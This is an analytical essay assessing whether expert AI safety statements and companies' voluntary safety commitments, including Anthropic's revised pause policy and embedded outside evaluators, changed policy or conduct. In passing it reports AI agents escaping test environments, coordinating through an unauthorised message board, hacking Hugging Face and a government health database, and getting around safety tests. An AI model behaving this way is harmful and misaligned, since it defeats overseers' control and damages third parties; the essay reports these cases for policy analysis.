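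No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Read generously, this was what the letter asked for. But Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and he did not attribute OpenAI's timetable to it. A survey of laboratories that spring might have found some compliance, but probably none of it was due to the letter.

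The letter had more success with legislators. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they asked the American president and the president of the European Commission to convene a world summit. The reply is evidence from decision-makers that the letter drew attention to AI, but not that it built support for a pause. These members were also already working on an AI law, and European governments had proposed including general-purpose AI in it in December 2022, so that idea didn't come from the letter.

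The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published an even shorter statement, just 22 words long, on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and many other scientists. The statement does not specify who should act, what they should do or when.

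Politicians nevertheless found it useful. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there.

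Britain had announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement on extinction came out. Sunak's government was already moving in this direction before the statement, though the timing suggests a response. In April it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, and their joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement may have given Sunak words for a policy he had already chosen, and may have made that policy easier to defend because the companies themselves had signed the warning he was repeating. Only the government's internal papers could show whether the summit would have taken place without the extinction statement.

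### What the scientists in Venice wanted from governments

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety made much more detailed requests. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of the Venice meeting, proposes three lines of work:

- National safety authorities would register powerful models, collect reports of incidents and agree on a plan for a severe one.
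- Developers whose models exceeded certain capability thresholds would have to submit a safety case, which is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it.
- Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay for research on AI safety and on ways to verify what developers and other states claim.

An international body would coordinate the authorities, and countries could restrict market access for those who did not comply. The signatories also suggest giving engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. Mittelstadt thinks AI development lacks such a duty, among other things. But the signatories set no dates, and they acknowledge that some of their ideas build on voluntary policies that companies already had.

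Two years later, national leaders asked for several measures, all of which the Venice scientists had proposed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), posted on the website of the President of Finland, asks for testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross capability thresholds.

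The resemblance is close, but the leaders credit only unnamed scientists and executives. OpenAI had also proposed an international inspectorate in May 2023, before the Venice meeting, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

The leaders gave a more immediate reason for acting: AI systems had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes one case from July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An incident like this might have moved the leaders to act even if the scientists had not met in Venice. The Venice statement also had no deadline, so researchers cannot look for a burst of activity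 around one, as they can with trial registrations.

The demands also became weaker. The scientists wanted governments to require audits and possibly penalise countries that did not comply. The leaders asked companies, which can't pass laws, for "mandatory" testing and proposed no penalties.

The request for money has had even less visible effect. The Venice signatories wanted the research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI investment this year is on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. Even 1 percent of that would be several billion dollars, and no government has announced a safety fund of that size.

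After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. These were the two countries IDAIS most wanted to bring together, and the scientists in Venice had asked for international plans for such incidents. However, the two governments were also working on crisis communications between their armed forces, and an AI channel fits naturally with that work. Neither government is known to have credited the scientists.

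### An evidence report and a research agenda

Governments agreed at Bletchley Park to support a scientific assessment led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report recommends no policy, so it can influence policy only when other people use it in their recommendations. This happened in California, where Newsom's experts cited it in their own report of June 2025 and legislators then wrote much of the experts' advice into SB 53. But the experts cited many other sources, and they would probably have recommended more disclosure and whistleblower protection even without Bengio's report.

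A better measure would be whether a finding in the report changed a decision. Suppose the report finds that a common safety test no longer works on models that can recognise it, and a regulator then drops that test from its rules and cites the finding. That would be good evidence that the report had influenced the decision, particularly if regulators who did not use the report kept the test.

The Singapore Consensus addresses researchers and funders, whose decisions are recorded in budgets. The organisers held the second meeting to "drive investment by private and public actors" in safety research. The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes many changes in AI since the first edition but names no grant or research programme that resulted from that edition. A policy post on the OECD's site mentions the first edition, which shows awareness of it. To show influence, researchers would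 have to find that the topics it lists gained funding faster than comparable topics it leaves out.

A year is a short time for a research agenda to have an effect, because funders set budgets in advance and doctoral projects take several years. The 2025 edition may still affect what researchers study, but the organisers would need to record spending now to have a chance of proving it later.

The 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement among experts on research priorities, but its contributors think research and better methods will not be enough unless stronger incentives and accountability make developers use those methods. They want standards and policy to bring everyday practice up to the level of the best available methods.

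Child safety is their clearest example. They describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove from a model. More research could help make safeguards harder to remove, but common standards and faster adoption depend on companies and governments using what researchers already know.

The NIH's consensus conferences had the same problem with doctors. The Singapore contributors acknowledge the problem in a document meant to attract research funding, which makes the admission more credible. But the organisers limited the project to technical research, so the contributors leave others to decide which incentives would work.

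### The red-lines request in December 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is easier to judge than most statements because it set a deadline. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In early December 2026 there was no such agreement and no sign of formal negotiations on one, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

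In September, two of the groups behind the 2025 call were already asking for a step much earlier in the process. They helped write AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which recalls the call's deadline and urges governments to "open negotiations on international thresholds". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The statement asks governments to limit it until developers can do it safely, and objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It is more specific than the 2025 call, which endorsed no particular red line, but it leaves governments to work out the threshold.

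On 24 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline would fall almost a year after the campaign's, and the framework would not have to ban anything.

Governments did reach three smaller agreements in the autumn of 2026:

| | Leaders' call, 21 September | US–China channel, 26 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
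|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, and the European Commission | The United States and China | Six countries and ten companies, with support from research groups |
| What it forbids | Nothing specific | Nothing announced | Nothing specific |
| Who would check | Outside evaluators, and perhaps a new institution | Nobody announced | National authorities and outside evaluators |
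| Who is missing | The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | All other countries | The US, China, Google and Meta |

The first column uses Stanciuc's (2026) count from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders' call stayed open for signature, and by 24 September AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government as signatories.

In Paris, companies signed the declaration alongside governments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped lead the red-lines campaign and had wanted a much stronger agreement, complained that the declaration was too weak. The criticism is fair, because a company can build a shutdown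 switch and still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release.

The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare models more easily, and a later agreement could use the same tests. But the two official English versions of the declaration differ on verification, which matters because an international red line would be worth little if nobody could check that developers were keeping to it. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves it out of the same list.

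The United States is the largest obstacle to a global agreement. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Several leading developers are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out much of frontier AI. A few governments could block what the campaigners had requested of "governments" in general.

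Another attempt may come through the G20, a group of large economies. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the group's presidency. Burnham had not signed the leaders' call when he announced this, so his aims may differ from the signatories'.

#### Did the campaign influence the smaller agreements?

The evidence that the campaign influenced even the smaller agreements is weak. The leaders' call does not mention the campaign. The Paris signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the leaders' call and the companies' promises in Seoul, but not the red-lines campaign. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He may have taken the phrase from the campaign,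 but diplomats had used it for decades, and the IDAIS scientists had applied it to AI in Beijing in 2024.

The politicians who signed the red-lines call include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Both had worked on AI laws before the campaign began, so they may have influenced it more than it influenced them.

A future agreement could also include limits that governments had already accepted. One of the campaign's examples of a possible red line is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and its organisers note that the United States and China had already agreed on this principle. Another is a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which they say all 193 UNESCO members had adopted. If a treaty next year included both bans, the campaign could reasonably claim to have helped make them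 enforceable, but not to have persuaded governments to accept them.

Defenders of the campaign could argue that 15 months was never enough to negotiate a treaty and that the deadline was meant to create urgency. That may be right. More than 27 leaders signed a call for human control of AI in the campaign's first year, and perhaps fewer would have done so without it. But AI agents were also hacking real systems that summer, which may have persuaded some leaders to sign. The two effects are hard to separate because there was no comparable group of leaders who had not heard from the campaigners.

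The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also wanted more than talk of coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the UN speeches but asked for practical solutions.

### Effects that are harder to grade

Scientists sometimes publish a statement to get politicians to discuss a subject, whatever they then decide. AI has reached the political agenda. According to the Center on International Cooperation, five delegations raised it in the UN General Assembly's annual debate four years ago, compared with 128 of 194 (66 percent) in September 2026. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI that month.

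Expert statements account for only an unknown part of this rise, because politicians had many other reasons to talk about AI. The earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have used AI, governments have competed to attract AI companies, and serious incidents have made the news. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

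A researcher could test whether the statement of 30 May 2023 affected the agenda by counting how often members of several parliaments mentioned extinction or loss of control in each week of that year. If mentions were already doubling every month, another doubling in June would not be evidence of an effect. A sudden rise in the first week of June would be stronger evidence, especially if many speakers quoted the statement and mentions of other AI topics did not also rise.

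Politicians may also have taken some of their vocabulary from experts. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call said they would pay attention to "model misalignment, including loss of control". Few people outside a small group of researchers used such terms when the Asilomar principles came out. Experts used the terms first, so they seem to have contributed to this change, though many books, papers and company reports also spread the terms. Officials need words for a danger before they can write rules about it, although naming the danger does not reduce it.

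Some researchers thought the 2023 statements directed limited political attention to the wrong place. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the pause letter by arguing that it distracted from harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and using data without permission. If they are right, a statement can put one subject on the agenda and still do damage by pushing another off it. But the two concerns need not compete. The leaders' call and the Paris Call both ask for independent evaluation, which could help with either.

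A prominent demand may also provoke opposition, so campaigners can't assume that more publicity will only help them. Trump spoke against a "globalist scheme" at a meeting where other leaders were calling for international oversight, though he might have opposed such oversight anyway.

Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists may have value even if nobody follows the statements they produce. These scientists had few regular opportunities to discuss the most dangerous uses of AI while their governments were restricting trade in advanced chips. The IDAIS and Singapore meetings provided some, and staff of Chinese and Western AI companies also took part. If a dangerous model began to spread across borders, people who already knew and trusted one another could exchange technical information faster.

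Supporters of such meetings often point to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and participants have said that their discussions helped make arms-control treaties possible. Much of the evidence for this influence comes from the participants' own memories, and they would naturally like to think the meetings mattered. But personal contact leaves little other evidence, so a strict grading would probably miss its effects even if they were large.

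The American and Chinese incident channel could provide better evidence of influence. The two governments will have to decide what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be and what technical details to share. If their definitions match those that scientists worked out together in Venice or Singapore, or if the same scientists advise both delegations, there will be stronger evidence than there is now that the scientists' meetings influenced policy. Officials could strengthen that evidence by recording where they got the definitions.

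## Whether companies kept the safety commitments they signed

No government had promised to follow the Asilomar principles or the Venice statement, but AI companies have signed promises about their own conduct, so outsiders can check whether they kept them. Companies made two sets of voluntary commitments that are old enough to assess, one to the White House in 2023 and the other at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

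### Eight promises and 30 questions

The White House collected its promises in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made the same eight promises:

- test their models for dangers, partly with outside testers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
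- protect their model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- support research on the harm AI might do to society
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most complete check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight loosely worded promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise on research into social harm became four questions, including whether the company protected children. They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

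Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the promises left a lot to the scorers' judgment. The whole team discussed the 117 combinations on which the two had disagreed and settled on a score for each.

The average company met 53.3 percent of the indicators, which the published abstract gives as 54. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3. Some indicators were much easier to meet than others:

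| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every danger the White House listed | 2 |
| Give safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
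| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Developers describe what their models can do in order to sell them. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum by joining the same government-run consortium. Far fewer met the indicators that would have required them to give up some secrecy or control.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon met at most one each, so the 16 companies together met at most 8 of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

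Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks by default. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47 percent.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no public proof that it had done what it promised, so a zero does not show that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company may protect its weights well and keep the details private because they would help a thief. Several of the 11 companies with a zero also build few models of their own, so they have less to protect.

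If ten companies all secured their model weights as promised but only three published evidence of it, their average score in a study of public documents would be 30 percent.

Scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child sexual exploitation there impossible to detect. The average score could therefore be higher or lower than the share of promises that companies kept.

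A zero is stronger evidence against a company when the company had good reason to publicize the practice being scored. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Such rewards only work if outsiders know about them, so the lack of public evidence probably means that these companies had no such scheme for their AI models.

A smaller check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review, which Wang's team describes, found much the same pattern. In 2024, Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. They had made progress on testing and watermarking but could show less on information sharing and reports from outsiders.

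### Early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. A defender of voluntary commitments could argue that the companies that took them most seriously, and cooperated on carrying them out, changed the most.

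That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The White House went first to the most prominent developers, which already had safety staff and published long reports on their models. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the promises suited these companies' existing business better. Crediting the promises for the scores would repeat the mistake of crediting a medical panel for a trend that was already under way.

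Signing early also seems to have made little difference. Inflection, the only one of the first seven signatories outside the Forum, scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the September group. Forum membership earned most of the points on an indicator about sharing information on risks, but that is one of 30 indicators and can account for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

A better study would apply the same 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, but companies could easily flatter themselves in such reports.

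### The Seoul deadline

The promises in Seoul were fewer and more specific. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that governments would need to back it with formal regulation. The British government was still adding names to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

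At least eight of the 20 signatories had published a framework by about the deadline. On 8 February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, so the Seoul commitments didn't prompt those. But several of the others published theirs in the days around the summit, much as drug companies' trial registrations clustered around the journal editors' deadline. This timing is among the better evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did, though it covers only a handful of companies and the change was the publication of a document.

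By December 2025 the number of companies with a published safety framework had risen to 12. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. By then companies also had legal reasons to write a framework, since California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice both call for one, so the later frameworks are weaker evidence that the Seoul promise influenced companies.

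Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were well over a year late and had faced no penalty.

#### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfills only part of what companies agreed to in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 frameworks included the main parts of that agreement.

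| Element | Signatories with it in December 2025, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A published framework | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Thresholds and both kinds of halting condition | 6 |

Ten months after the deadline, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), or 30 percent of the signatories, had a document with all the main parts. This result, in the last row, comes from comparing METR's lists. METR counted a part as present even if the company had worded it weakly.

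*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' frameworks and found their commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median framework scored about 18 percent, while a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because at least one company had already adopted each of these practices.

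A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The panel complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

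These grades deserve some caution because the Institute campaigns for stricter rules and its panel included Stuart Russell, who helped write several of the expert statements. The seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute published only the average grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. But both reviews criticise vague wording, which anyone can check in the frameworks.

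### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies rewrite their frameworks, so a count on one date leaves out later changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy's best-known promise was that Anthropic would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

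| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause the training of more powerful models | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or deploy the model | A rival reaches the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards | Anthropic judges whether either condition holds |

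The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was worded indirectly: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions sounded firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of causing a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. A footnote contained the exception, which applied if rivals were less careful.

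Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards moved to the industry list, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has a clear lead or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards. Suppose six companies, including Anthropic, are close to building such a model. Four have strong safeguards, Anthropic isn't ready, and the sixth is careless. Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, the careless company releases it from its promise to delay, and would release the others too if they copied the clause.

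#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement, since researchers at RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable states.

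The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI describe another argument for the change. The old policy gave a company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because admitting it meant having to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause.

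Anthropic also claims that the old policy worked in some respects. It says that having to meet its own standard led staff to develop better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. The company's account is plausible because the promise was specific and a launch depended on it. This is also a rare case in which a voluntary commitment seems to have changed a product.

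#### The critics

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post explaining the revised policy, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company to pause, and that he should hold the company to it.

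Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a more effective warning to governments than any report. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they did not expect it to keep. They also valued its new Risk Reports, which cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

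Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before breaking it. The company wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others carried on. This distinction makes little difference to anyone who relied on the promise. A promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons to continue, and a company that can cancel the promise as that moment approaches has committed to very little. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's agreement in Seoul that, whatever its rivals did, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

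The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund had worried that companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. But that revision can't explain all of these changes, because some frameworks published for the Seoul deadline a year earlier already had exceptions that applied if competitors were careless.

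#### A threshold and a pause in November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would count the threshold as met if, among other things, it observed or expected progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's assessment of its newest released model, dated a day earlier, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold.

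This fits the argument that companies admit more when doing so harms them less. A critic could equally point out that Anthropic removed the pause nine months before it might have had to use it.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was in place for more than two years, but the company paused only after dropping it. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training as well. A study comparing the company's written policy with its conduct would have found little connection between them.

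Anthropic had other reasons to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been the company's allies. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which is some evidence against the claim that a company cannot afford to pause alone. However, one day's trading doesn't show much about what a long delay would cost. Because it made no written promise, Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes.

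In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the smaller goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. The company recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was not binding, but it had a deadline and a test, which Anthropic both set and marked itself. Meeting it also required much less sacrifice than a pause.

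### Letting outsiders in

Nearly all of this evidence comes from documents that companies chose to publish. Ontario's obstetricians could also describe their own practice, but researchers learned what they actually did only from hospital records. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began to let outsiders see material closer to those records.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers give "embedded evaluators" the same access as employees. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some information.

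METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

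That may well be a good reason, but it is also convenient. Readers learn what METR concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence it saw, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, but an earlier version of the company's filing had already warned that it might cross the threshold "imminently".

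OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work within an agreed scope. The four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a deletion. If an assessor found a serious fault in May and OpenAI released the model in June, customers and regulators would not learn of the fault until the report came out in August, two months after the release.

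METR assesses both companies, so anything its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. OpenAI's four assessors reduce this problem only if their scopes overlap enough for them to check one another.

None of these outsiders can stop a release, so their influence depends on what they publish and whether a regulator, an investor or the company's own board acts on it. Other developers are under even less pressure to admit them. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical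 and sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The company decides whether both conditions hold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them. Anthropic also promises to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is the closest thing to a regular audit of its commitments, but it will not assess whether the procedures made any model safer.

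Assessors with this much access could also find out whether a commitment changes what a company does, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. They could compare the plans a company made for a model before signing, including how many weeks of testing it intended to do, with what it did afterwards. Such plans are confidential, so the company would have to agree before the assessors could publish the comparison.
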